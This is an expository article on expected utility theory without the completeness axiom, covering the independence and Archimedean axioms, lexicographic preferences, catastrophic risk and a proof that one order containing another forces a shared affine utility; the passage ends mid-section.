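# Archimedean continuity, independence and incomplete preference: when two preference orders share one utility function

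## Preferences, lotteries and what it means for two orders to share a utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational person ranks options whose results depend on chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved its central theorem in the 1940s. If a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, each prize can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, with each prize weighted by its probability. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or counts them as equally good. Without completeness, the person may leave some pairs unranked. A single number per option cannot describe such preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

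People with incomplete preferences still have to choose. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, therefore describe a decision maker by two orders. The first is incomplete and contains the comparisons that the person can convince others to accept. The second is complete, so it settles every choice, but it meets a lower standard, which is that nobody can convince the person it is wrong. Whether the two orders share a utility function depends on which axioms each satisfies and how the second relates to the first.

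Doubts about completeness are about as old as the theorem. As McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" that an idealization that assumes completeness was appropriate or even convenient. They suggested an alternative in which utility has several components, but did not develop it. Aumann (1962) gave the first systematic treatment in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He granted that all the axioms misdescribe real people, but he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has arguably made a mistake and ought to fix it, but it is much less clear what mistake a person makes by having no view about two very different options.

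### Unranked is not the same as tied

The notation x ≽ y means that a person considers x at least as good as y. The relation ≽ is a preorder if it is reflexive (x ≽ x for every x) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the person is indifferent, written x ∼ y. If neither holds, which the definition of a preorder allows, x and y are incomparable, or unranked. Completeness requires only that no pair be incomparable.

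In a complete order, "y is not at least as good as x" means the same as "x is better than y". In an incomplete order it does not, because x and y may be unranked. Gilboa and colleagues therefore warn that starting from the weak relation ≽ rather than the strict relation ≻ is not an innocuous choice when some pairs are unranked.

Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them, although in both cases the person prefers neither. Improving one option slightly can reveal the difference. In Joseph Raz's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, the legal career with a slightly higher salary would be better than the musical one, but to many people it does not seem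 better.

Let A be the legal career, B the musical one and A⁺ the improved legal career, so that A⁺ ≻ A. Suppose A ∼ B. Then A⁺ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A⁺ ≽ B by transitivity. If B ≽ A⁺ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A⁺ would give A ≽ A⁺, which contradicts A⁺ ≻ A. So A⁺ ≻ B. Someone who is indifferent between A and B must therefore prefer any improved version of A to B, however small the improvement. If a person does not prefer A⁺ to B, they are not indifferent between A and B, and if they also prefer neither A nor B to the other, the two careers are unranked.

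One preorder with this pattern ranks a job as at least as good as another exactly when it offers at least as much pay and at least as many days of leave. Suppose job A pays 60,000 with 20 days of leave, and job B pays 50,000 with 30 days. They are unranked. If A's pay rises to 61,000, they remain unranked, although the new A is plainly better than the old one. If A's leave rises to 30 days instead, A beats B. The test can therefore disprove indifference but not establish it. If an improvement to A doesn't make it better than B, the two were not indifferent. If it does, they may still have been unranked before, because an improvement that is large enough, or of the right kind, can produce a ranking where there was none.

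According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the test in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. In de Sousa's case, a person has no preference between keeping their virtue and giving it up for $1,000, and still has none when the offer rises to $1,500.

Philosophers have often used the test to argue that rational people may have incomplete preferences, but Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that this argument relies on transitivity. Someone more attached to completeness can start from the same three judgements (neither A nor B is better, A⁺ beats A, A⁺ does not beat B), infer that A and B are tied, and conclude that transitivity fails. A defender of both axioms can reject the judgements, as Donald Regan does, and say that a rational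 person in this position should only be uncertain which career is better. Other philosophers attribute apparent incomparability to vagueness in "at least as good as", or, like Ruth Chang, to a fourth relation, being "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Raleigh seems right that the test alone cannot settle which axiom to give up. It does establish the narrower point that matters for the mathematics, which is that unranked and tied pairs behave differently in any preorder, since a preorder is transitive by definition.

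Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that choice behaviour can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness if the usual consistency condition on choices is relaxed. They dispute the view, held by many economists, that whatever people choose reveals a complete preference, so that no observer could ever tell the two apart. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, ran a laboratory experiment on choices without risk and used computational methods to recover strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness from the data.

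### Lotteries and affine utility

So far the options could be anything, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utility requires options that can be combined by chance. A lottery is a list of prizes, each with a chance attached, where the chances add up to 1. A sure prize counts as the lottery that yields it with chance 1. Given lotteries x and y and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αx + (1−α)y yields x with chance α and y with chance 1−α. Multiplying out the chances turns the mixture into an ordinary lottery. For example, mixing the middle of three prizes half and half with a fair coin toss between the best and the worst gives the middle prize with chance 0.5 and each of the other two with chance 0.25.

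The plus sign combines outcomes into a lottery, not a physical blend. McCarthy and colleagues note that the axioms of expected utility would be odd requirements on someone's taste for different proportions of coffee, milk and sugar in one cup. The axioms become plausible when chance determines which one of the outcomes the person gets.

An affine utility is a real-valued function u on lotteries that averages over chances:

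u(αx + (1−α)y) = αu(x) + (1−α)u(y).

Applying the equation repeatedly shows that a lottery's utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that prize. If there are three prizes, their three utilities determine the utility of every lottery. The function u represents an order when x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). The proof that such a function exists for a complete order uses axioms about mixtures.

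Suppose the prizes are worst, middle and best, and compare three candidate utilities.

| Utility | Worst | Middle | Best | Even chance of best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20u + 10 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 20 |

All three functions rank the sure prizes in the same order, but they don't all rank lotteries the same way. The even gamble is better than the middle prize under u (0.5 against 0.4) but worse under v (0.5 against 0.6). The function in the third row agrees with u about this pair (20 against 18) and every other pair of lotteries, because it equals au + b with a = 20 and b = 10. Replacing u by au + b, with a greater than 0, is called a positive affine transformation. It multiplies the average utility of each lottery by a and adds b, which cannot reverse a comparison. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of transformation,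 since it changes only the unit and the zero point.

No choice of a and b turns u into v. Matching the worst prize requires b = 0, matching the best then requires a = 1, and with those values u stays as it was, with the middle prize at 0.4. What separates the two functions is how far up the middle prize lies between the worst and the best:

(u(middle) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

This ratio is 0.4 for u, 0.6 for v, and (18 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.4 for the third row. Changing the unit and zero does not change it. The ratio is also the chance of the best prize at which a gamble between the best and worst prizes is exactly as good as the middle prize for sure. A person who ranks by u is indifferent when that chance is 0.4, and a person who ranks by v is indifferent when it is 0.6. At any chance from 0.4 to 0.6, they rank the gamble and the middle prize differently. To "have the same utility"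 therefore means to have the same function up to a positive affine transformation, which requires more than agreeing about sure prizes.

### Acts, states and a common utility

If one affine utility represents two orders over lotteries, the two orders are identical. The notion of sharing a utility becomes useful when the options also involve uncertainty without known chances. A state of the world is a full description of whatever the person is unsure about. An act assigns a lottery to each state, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. A mixture of two acts yields, in each state, the corresponding mixture of their lotteries.

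Gilboa and colleagues use a bet with two states. Act f gives the best prize in the first state and the worst in the second, and act g does the reverse. The utility u above assigns these prizes 1 and 0, so f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). If the first state has probability p, the expected utility of f is p and that of g is 1−p.

Suppose the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A cautious way to compare acts is the unanimity rule, which ranks one act at least as high as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. The rule leaves f and g unranked, because f has expected utility 0.3 and g has 0.7 at p = 0.3, and the reverse holds at p = 0.7. Let f⁺ be a slight improvement on f that gives, in the second state, a 10% chance of the best prize and otherwise the worst, a lottery with utility 0.1. At p = 0.3, the expected utility of f⁺ is 0.3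 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, still below 0.7 for g, while at p = 0.7 it is 0.73, above 0.3 for g. So f⁺ and g are also unranked, as the small-improvement test requires.

If the person must choose, they need some complete order. They could use the maxmin rule, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The lowest value is 0.3 for both f and g, so the rule ranks them equally, and f⁺, with a lowest value of 0.37, now beats g. They could instead settle on a single probability, say p = 0.6, and then f beats g, 0.6 against 0.4. These two complete orders and the unanimity rule treat the uncertainty quite differently, but all three use the same u.

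A constant act yields the same lottery x in both states, so its expected utility is pu(x) + (1−p)u(x) = u(x) for every p. Each of the three rules therefore ranks constant acts by u alone, regardless of beliefs. Two orders over acts share a utility when the same affine function represents how each ranks the constant acts. They may still disagree about acts whose results depend on the state.

For an incomplete order to have a single utility in this sense, it must rank all the constant acts. Gilboa and colleagues assume this and call it C-completeness. In their model, people may be unable to compare f with g because they do not know how likely the states are, but they can always rank the prizes. This excludes the person in Raz's example who cannot rank a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist. Where tastes are incomplete, a set of utilities must replace the single utility, as in Dubra,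 Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001).

If the incomplete order ranks constant acts by one affine utility and the complete order by another, nothing so far prevents the first from being u and the second v. The person could then justify choosing the even gamble over the middle prize, but would choose the middle prize anyway. One remedy is to require that whenever x is at least as good as y in the incomplete order, it is also at least as good in the complete order. The complete order then contains the incomplete one and is called a completion of it. Containment rules out this particular conflict over the middle prize. The general problem is to find which axioms on each order, together with containment, guarantee that the two utilities differ only in unit and zero point.

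## What independence and the Archimedean axiom each contribute to an affine utility

The standard proof derives an affine utility from a single complete order by comparing each lottery with gambles between a very good result and a very bad one. The aim is to find the gamble that the person considers exactly as good as the lottery. Besides completeness and transitivity, the proof needs independence, which concerns mixing the same thing into two lotteries, and the Archimedean axiom, which concerns small changes in the chances.

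Independence requires that x ≽ y hold exactly when αx + (1−α)z ≽ αy + (1−α)z, for every z and every α strictly between 0 and 1. The usual argument for it is that the person gets z with probability 1−α either way, so the comparison should depend only on x and y.

Mixture continuity, which Gilboa and colleagues call Archimedean continuity, requires that the weights α at which αx + (1−α)y ≽ z form a closed set, and likewise the weights at which z ≽ αx + (1−α)y. So if a mixture stays at least as good as z while its weights approach a limit, it is still at least as good as z at the limit. The Archimedean axiom is a different condition with a similar purpose. It requires that if x ≻ y ≻ z, some mixture of x and z is better than y and another is worse. However bad z is, a gamble between x and z is better than y if the chance of z is small enough.

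Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953 that a complete preorder has an affine utility exactly when it satisfies independence and mixture continuity. Their treatment requires a notion of closeness only between the numbers α, not between lotteries as earlier treatments did. Their independence axiom is also very weak. As Qin and Shubik (2015) state it in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, if x ∼ z, then a fair coin toss between x and y must be just as good as one between z and y. The steps below follow a much easier proof in Denti (2015), *Expected Utility*, which assumes independence in full.

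### Calibrating a lottery

Suppose some lottery b is at least as good as every other, some lottery w is at most as good as every other, and b ≻ w. (If b ∼ w, the person is indifferent between all lotteries and a constant function represents the order.) Let m(α) be the mixture αb + (1−α)w.

Independence implies that m(α) gets better as α rises. For example, it implies that m(0.8) is better than m(0.6). Since b ≻ w, mixing 20% of w into both gives m(0.8) ≻ w. The lottery m(0.6) is the same as 75% of m(0.8) and 25% of w, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. By independence, replacing that 25% of w with m(0.8) improves the lottery, and the result is m(0.8) itself, so m(0.8) ≻ m(0.6). The same argument works for any α greater than β, with β/α in place of 75%.

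The next step is to find a chance α at which m(α) is as good as a given lottery x. Let A be the set of chances at which m(α) ≽ x, and B the set at which x ≽ m(α). The number 1 belongs to A because b is best, and 0 belongs to B because w is worst. Every number between 0 and 1 belongs to A or B by completeness, and both sets are closed by mixture continuity. An interval cannot be split into two non-empty closed sets with no point in common, so some α belongs to both A and B, and x ∼ m(α) for that α.

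Independence makes this α unique because it implies that m(α) ≻ m(β) whenever α > β. If x were indifferent to both m(α) and m(β), transitivity would give m(α) ∼ m(β), contradicting this ranking. The proof sets u(x) equal to this α.

Calibrating the middle prize also requires completeness. Suppose someone ranks two lotteries only when two utilities agree, and those utilities put the middle prize at 0.4 and 0.6, as u and v did in the earlier table. For this person, m(α) is at least as good as the middle prize when α is 0.6 or more, and at most as good when α is 0.4 or less. Both sets of α are closed, but they do not overlap. At α = 0.5 the gamble and the middle prize are unranked, and no α makes them equally good.

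Transitivity implies that u represents the order. Since x ∼ m(u(x)) and y ∼ m(u(y)), x ≽ y holds exactly when m(u(x)) ≽ m(u(y)), which holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Transitivity of indifference is a stronger idealization than it looks. Denti points out that if a person is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by less than some tiny amount, transitivity implies that they are indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

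To show that u is affine, use independence twice, first to replace x by its calibrating gamble and then to replace y:

λx + (1−λ)y ∼ λm(u(x)) + (1−λ)y ∼ λm(u(x)) + (1−λ)m(u(y)).

The last lottery yields b with probability λu(x) + (1−λ)u(y) and w otherwise, so this probability is the utility of the mixture on the left. If x has utility 0.4 and y has utility 0.9, a fair coin toss between them has utility 0.65.

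Finally, let v be any other affine utility for the same order. Because x ∼ m(u(x)),

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1−u(x))v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)]u(x) + v(w).

The function v is a positive affine transformation of u, since v(b) is greater than v(w). Once v has values at b and w, the calibrating chances fix all its other values. Two complete orders that agree on b, w and every calibrating chance therefore have the same utility.

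With finitely many prizes, the other axioms guarantee a best and a worst lottery. If the prizes have no upper or lower limit, as with sums of money, Denti picks any two lotteries with b ≻ w, assigns them utilities 1 and 0, and extends the scale beyond them. Suppose z is better than b, and b is exactly as good as a 25% chance of z and a 75% chance of w. Then z gets utility 4, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. Calibrating within a wider range of lotteries gives the same number, so the utilities from different ranges form a single function.

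### Independence without the Archimedean axiom

A person faces lotteries with three possible outcomes: dying, staying alive, and staying alive with an extra £5. They always choose the lottery with the smaller chance of death, and consider the chance of the £5 only when the chances of death are equal. This preference order is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

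This order is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. Mixing z into both x and y with weight 1−α multiplies the difference between their chances of death, and the difference between their chances of £5, by α. Neither difference changes sign, so the mixtures are ranked in the same order as x and y.

The Archimedean axiom fails if staying alive with £5 is better than staying alive, which is better than dying, but no mixture of £5 and death with a positive chance of death is better than staying alive. The calibration proof then breaks down at the search for α. Let b be the £5 prize and w be death. When we calibrate staying alive, the set A contains only the number 1, and B contains every number below 1. Together they cover the whole interval, as completeness requires, but B is not closed and the two sets have no point in common.

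No affine utility can represent this order. It would give the £5 prize a higher number than staying alive, so a lottery between £5 and death would also get a higher number than staying alive if the chance of £5 were high enough, whatever number death had. But the order ranks every such lottery with a positive chance of death below staying alive. Non-affine real-valued functions cannot represent the order either. For each chance of death below 1, the lotteries with that chance and different chances of £5 would have values spanning an interval, and the intervals for different chances of death could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a rational number that no other interval contained, which is impossible because there are uncountably many chances of death and only countably many rational numbers.

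These preferences can be represented by two numbers per lottery, the chance of survival and the chance of £5, compared in that order. Nakamura credits Melvin Hausner (1954) with the first lexicographic theory of this kind. In Hausner's representation, a lottery's utility is a vector in which each component is an expected value and earlier components take priority over later ones. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the representation more directly, by sorting the intervals between lotteries into classes. In the example, the interval from death to survival belongs to a higher class than the interval from survival to survival with £5. Some writers instead use a single number from a larger number system. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes such utilities, which can be infinitesimal. The person above then has the utility "chance of survival plus ε times the chance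 of £5", where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

Independence makes the utility average over chances, and the Archimedean axiom ensures that one real number is enough. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove that any preorder satisfying independence has a representation that averages over chances, even without completeness or any continuity axiom, provided that the representation can take suitable collections of lexicographic vectors as values.

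### Continuity without independence

Investors sometimes score a gamble by its mean payoff minus a penalty for its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. One such score is the mean minus one tenth of the variance, with payoffs in pounds.

| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 for sure | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| £10 for sure | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Even chance of £20 or nothing | 10 | 100 | 0 |
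| Even chance of £10 or nothing | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |

This rule correctly ranks £20 above £10. But if each is mixed half and half with nothing, the rule ranks an even chance of £10 above an even chance of £20. This reversal violates independence. It also looks like a mistake by any standard, since both gambles win on the same coin toss and the gamble for £20 pays more.

The rule satisfies the other axioms. It gives every lottery a number, so the order is complete and transitive. The mean and variance of a mixture change smoothly with its weights, so the order satisfies mixture continuity, and with it the Archimedean axiom. The score is a real-valued utility for the order, but no affine utility represents it. An affine function that puts £20 above £10 must also put the even chance of £20 above the even chance of £10, which this order does not do.

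Calibration fails here in a different way from the lexicographic case. With £20 and nothing as the reference points, a gamble that pays £20 with chance α has the score 20α − 40α(1−α). This is 0 at α = 0, falls to −2.5 at α = 0.25, and returns to 0 at α = 0.5. So a larger chance of the better prize is not always an improvement, and getting nothing for sure has two calibrating chances, 0 and 0.5. Even where the calibrating chance is unique, the scale does not average over chances. The chance that calibrates £10 is about 0.81, so averaging would calibrate an even chance of £10 at half of that, about 0.40. Under the rule, it calibrates at about 0.60.

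### Two continuity axioms with the same effect

The calibration proof above uses mixture continuity, but the Archimedean axiom would also have worked. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, collect the classical results that an order has an affine utility exactly when it is complete, transitive and independent and satisfies either of these two axioms. They credit the mixture-continuity version to Herstein and Milnor, and the Archimedean version to von Neumann and Morgenstern and to Jensen (1967).

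Mixture continuity and completeness together imply the Archimedean axiom. Suppose x ≻ y ≻ z. By mixture continuity, the set of weights α at which y ≽ αx + (1−α)z is closed. It excludes 1, because x ≻ y, so it also excludes all weights close enough to 1. At those weights y is not at least as good as the mixture, so by completeness the mixture is better than y. The same reasoning near 0 gives a mixture that is worse than y.

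The opposite direction also needs independence. Let x be a lottery strictly between b and w, and let α\* be the threshold at which m(α) begins to be better than x as α rises from 0. If m(α\*) were better than x, then by the Archimedean axiom some mixture of m(α\*) and w would still be better than x. That mixture contains a smaller chance of b, so α\* would not be the threshold. If m(α\*) were worse than x, then by the same axiom some mixture of m(α\*) and b would still be worse than x, and the threshold would have to be higher. So m(α\*) is neither better nor worse than x, and by completeness the two are indifferent. The rest of the calibration proof is unchanged.

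An order with an affine utility u satisfies mixture continuity. The weights α in [0, 1] at which αx + (1−α)y ≽ z are the solutions of αu(x) + (1−α)u(y) ≥ u(z). This inequality is linear in α, so its solutions in [0, 1] form a closed set.

*Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) gives an example that shows why independence is needed. Suppose each number between 0 and 1 is a chance of winning some prize, and a person is indifferent among all rational chances, indifferent among all irrational chances, and prefers any rational chance to any irrational one. This order is complete and transitive. It satisfies the Archimedean axiom because rational and irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close to each other, so there is always a suitable mixture nearby. It is not mixture continuous, since the chances at least as good as 0.5 are exactly the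 rational ones, and a sequence of rational numbers can have an irrational limit. It also violates independence. The person is indifferent between winning for sure and losing for sure, so independence requires indifference after a sure loss is mixed into each with weight 1−α. The chances of winning are then α and 0, and if α is irrational, the person prefers 0.

The equivalence also depends on completeness, and without it the two axioms come apart.

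### A small chance of catastrophe

No finite list of choices could refute the Archimedean axiom, which can make it seem like a technicality. Someone who turns down a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster might still accept it if the chance were one in a billion. Galaabaatar and colleagues describe both continuity axioms as empirically non-falsifiable in principle.

Indifference can, however, provide evidence in the axiom's favour. Bauch (2024), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, proves that for a weak preference over lotteries with finitely many prizes that satisfies independence, continuity is equivalent to the existence of indifferent lotteries that span a hyperplane. With three prizes, the lotteries fill a triangle and a hyperplane is a line, so continuity follows if the person is indifferent between even one pair of different lotteries. The lexicographic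 person above has no such pair, because two different lotteries with the same chance of death must differ in the chance of £5, which then settles the comparison.

An old objection to continuity is that a rational person may have lexicographic preferences. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, recalls an example from Luce and Raiffa in which someone with a very good life can gamble on making it marginally better, at some risk of death. In an example from Larry Temkin, the gain is one extra dollar a year for someone with a very high income, and the risk is a lifetime with no income. Many people feel that no chance of such a gain, however high, is worth any risk of such a loss. If that judgement is rationally permissible, rationality does not require continuity.

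The standard reply is that people take such risks all the time. Someone who drops a £5 note will cross the road again to pick it up, although a car might kill them. The axiom is also weak, because it sets no limit on how small the chance of disaster may be. Suppose a person would risk death for £5 only if the chance of dying were at most one in 100 million. The difference in utility between life and death is then about 100 million times the difference that £5 makes. The axiom would also allow a ratio of a trillion. McCarthy and colleagues interpret it as excluding only differences that are infinitely larger than others.

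Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, accept that people cross the road but deny that this shows that someone who refuses to cross is unreasonable. Another argument for the axiom is that a person who always refuses tiny risks will, over a lifetime, give up large gains to avoid a total risk that may still be small. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing is not. This seems right, but it leaves a person with lexicographic preferences in an awkward position, because they have to follow those preferences in every choice. Two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of death, so the £5 would almost never affect what they choose.

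A more interesting argument starts from small steps. Temkin imagines a series of yearly incomes that starts above a million dollars and falls one dollar at a time to zero. Continuity seems harmless between neighbouring incomes, because a large enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a risk of losing one. Temkin argued that this mild assumption leads to continuity for the extreme case. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof already assumed a real-valued expected utility, from which continuity follows trivially. They gave a better proof that needs only transitivity of indifference and the principle that replacing a prize with an equally good one leaves a lottery equally good, which follows from independence.

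With five outcomes a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e, suppose that each of b, c and d is exactly as good as an even gamble between its two neighbours. (The proof works for any chances strictly between 0 and 1.) Then b ∼ ½a + ½c. Replace c by the even gamble between b and d, and then d by the even gamble between c and e. The result is

b ∼ ½a + ¼b + ⅛c + ⅛e.

So b is exactly as good as a lottery that has a one-in-eight chance of the worst outcome and a best prize only one step better than b. In a series with a million steps, the corresponding chance would be tiny but still positive. This result is weaker than continuity, which requires a simple gamble between a and e, but it is enough to contradict the judgement that no such risk is ever acceptable.

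Keeping that judgement means giving up another assumption. A lexicographic theory denies that small steps can lead from comfort to disaster, since at least one step must cross into a different order of magnitude. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that the replacement principle is notoriously controversial, but they think continuity between neighbours is more likely to be false. They compare it to the premise of the sorites paradox that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Rejecting continuity is hard to accept in Temkin's series, because at some particular dollar, no chance of gaining one more would make up for the risk of losing one.

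Giving up independence does not help much, because the same conclusion follows from the trade-off principle that Stefánsson puts in its place. Under this principle, if the bad prize in a gamble becomes one step worse, a higher chance of the good prize can make up for it. Applying the principle repeatedly takes the bad prize down to the worst outcome. To protect the judgement about catastrophes, Stefánsson restricts both continuity between neighbours and the trade-off principle to outcomes above a threshold. In an example with ten outcomes, of which only the worst is catastrophic, continuity then holds among the other nine. If the person's preferences over lotteries on those nine are also complete and independent, the calibration proof gives those preferences an affine utility, and only the catastrophic outcome may need a separate component.

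## Why one order containing another forces the same utility

If two orders over the same lotteries both satisfy the axioms of the calibration proof, the proof gives an affine utility u for one and an affine utility v for the other, but it does not relate u to v. Suppose the order with utility v contains the order with utility u, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) always implies v(x) ≥ v(y).

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, prove that if u and v are nonconstant affine functions on a convex set, then u(x) ≥ u(y) implies v(x) ≥ v(y) for all x and y exactly when v = au + b for some a > 0 and some b. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, as the set of all lotteries does.) Since u then equals (v − b)/a, each function is a positive affine transformation of the other. Later papers cite the result as Corollary B.3, its number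 in the version published in 2004. Functions that aren't affine can satisfy the implication without being related in this way. For example, a ranking of students by letter grade contains the ranking by percentage mark, because a higher mark never earns a lower grade. But grades ignore many differences between marks, and a school can move the grade boundaries without breaking the containment.

If v = au + b with a positive, the implication is obvious. The converse takes some work.

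### The proof

The proof uses changes from one lottery to another. With three prizes, the difference x − y lists the change in each prize's probability when moving from y to x. For example, if the prizes are listed from worst to best, moving from the middle prize for sure to an even gamble between the worst and the best gives (0.5, −1, 0.5).

Let D be the set of all t(x − y), where x and y are lotteries and t is a positive number. D is a vector space, which means that sums and multiples of its members also belong to it. Swapping x and y changes the sign of a difference, and x − x is zero. For sums,

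t(x − y) + s(x′ − y′) = (t + s)(p − q),

where p mixes x and x′ in the proportions t to s, and q mixes y and y′ in the same proportions. Both p and q are lotteries because the set of lotteries is convex.

Now define U on D by U(t(x − y)) = t(u(x) − u(y)), and define V from v in the same way. The value of U must not depend on how a difference is written. If t(x − y) = s(x′ − y′), then tx + sy′ = sx′ + ty. Dividing by t + s turns each side into a mixture, and because u is affine,

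tu(x) + su(y′) = su(x′) + tu(y).

Rearranging shows that both ways of writing the difference give the same value of U. The formula for sums shows that U is linear, so U(d + e) = U(d) + U(e). Neither U nor V is zero everywhere, since u and v are not constant.

Containment now means that U(d) ≥ 0 implies V(d) ≥ 0, so no d has U(d) > 0 > V(d). No d has U(d) < 0 < V(d) either, because −d would then have U(−d) > 0 > V(−d). U and V therefore never have opposite signs.

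The zero set of U is the set of differences at which U is zero, and the zero set of V is defined the same way. If U(z) ≠ 0, every difference d can be written as cz + k, where c = U(d)/U(z) and U(k) = 0. So a vector space that contains the zero set of U and at least one difference outside it contains all of D. The same holds for V. If the two zero sets differ, neither contains the other, because otherwise the larger one would be all of D and its function would be zero everywhere.

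Suppose they do differ. Then some d₁ has U(d₁) = 0 and V(d₁) ≠ 0, and some d₂ has V(d₂) = 0 and U(d₂) ≠ 0. Reversing signs where necessary makes V(d₁) positive and U(d₂) negative. Adding the two differences gives

U(d₁ + d₂) = U(d₂) < 0 and V(d₁ + d₂) = V(d₁) > 0.

These are opposite signs, which containment excludes. So U and V have the same zero set.

It remains to compare their sizes. Choose z with U(z) > 0 and write d = cz + k as before. Since k is in the shared zero set, V(d) = cV(z) = aU(d), where a = V(z)/U(z). This a is not zero, because z lies outside the zero set, and it is not negative, because U and V never have opposite signs. For any fixed lottery x₀, then, v(x) − v(x₀) = a(u(x) − u(x₀)), and therefore

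v(x) = au(x) + [v(x₀) − au(x₀)].

The bracket is the constant b.

The step with d₁ and d₂ also shows how to find two lotteries that different utilities rank in opposite orders. Suppose u and v both assign 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best, but u assigns 0.2 to the middle prize and v assigns it 0.3. Let d₁ = (−0.8, 1, −0.2), for which U is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and V is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Let d₂ = (−0.7, 1, −0.3), for which V is 0 and U is −0.1. Their sum is (−1.5, 2, −0.5), which is twice the change from a gamble with a 25% chance of the best prize to the middle prize for sure. The gamble is better than the middle prize under u (0.25 against 0.2) but worse under v (0.25 against 0.3).

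The chance of 25% is halfway between the two calibrating chances. If these had been 0.2 and 0.2001, the orders would still have disagreed, but only about gambles with chances between those values. Exact equality of the utilities therefore requires containment for every pair of lotteries. A finite check can show only that they are approximately equal. For example, if two orders never disagree when comparing the middle prize with gambles at each whole percentage, their calibrating chances differ by at most one percentage point.

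### How much agreement is enough

The proof used containment only to show that U and V never have opposite signs. A weaker assumption is enough for this, namely that u and v never strictly rank two lotteries in opposite ways. Under this assumption, v can strictly rank a pair to which u assigns equal utility, which containment forbids. Ghirardato and colleagues prove the result in this form for linear functions and then derive the version with containment. So if a person's two orders both have nonconstant affine utilities and the orders differ, then for some pair x and y the person strictly prefers x in one order and y in the other.

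De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, compare several such conditions in a more general problem, where one function depends on any number of others. With only one other function, their results for affine u and v reduce to these:

| Condition, for all x and y | What follows |
|---|---|
| u(x) = u(y) implies v(x) = v(y) | v = au + b, where a may have either sign or be zero |
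| u(x) ≥ u(y) implies v(x) ≥ v(y) | v = au + b with a ≥ 0 |
| u(x) > u(y) implies v(x) > v(y), and u is not constant | v = au + b with a > 0 |

Preserving indifference is enough to make v an affine function of u, but it doesn't determine the sign of the slope. For example, an order and its reverse have the same indifferent pairs, with v = −u. Preserving strict preference makes the slope positive and ensures that v is not constant, so we don't need to assume that separately.

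De Meyer and Mongin were working on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining individual preferences into one social preference. As stated by Danan and colleagues in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, it assumes that society and every individual have expected utilities. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with no negative weights, plus a constant, if and only if society ranks x at least as high as y whenever every individual does. The containment lemma is the case of a society with one member, where society must either adopt that person's utility or be indifferent between all lotteries. With more members, different weights are possible because unanimous agreement may leave some lotteries unranked.

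The lemma can also impose a common utility when the aim is to compare how much ambiguity people perceive, not their tastes. Ghirardato and colleagues say that a person unambiguously prefers f to g if they weakly prefer f to g and still do when any third act is mixed into both in the same proportion. One person perceives more ambiguity than another if all of the first person's unambiguous preferences are also unambiguous preferences of the other. For constant acts, unambiguous preference is the same as ordinary preference, so the first person's preferences over constant acts must be contained in the other's, and the lemma gives both people the same utility. The definition therefore cannot compare two people with different attitudes to risk, however different their information.

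### Counterexamples when a hypothesis fails

De Meyer and Mongin's version of the lemma requires only that u and v have a convex joint range, not that they be affine. The joint range is the set of points (u(x), v(x)) for all options x. If u and v are affine, the point for a mixture of two options lies on the line segment between their points, so a convex set of options has a convex joint range.

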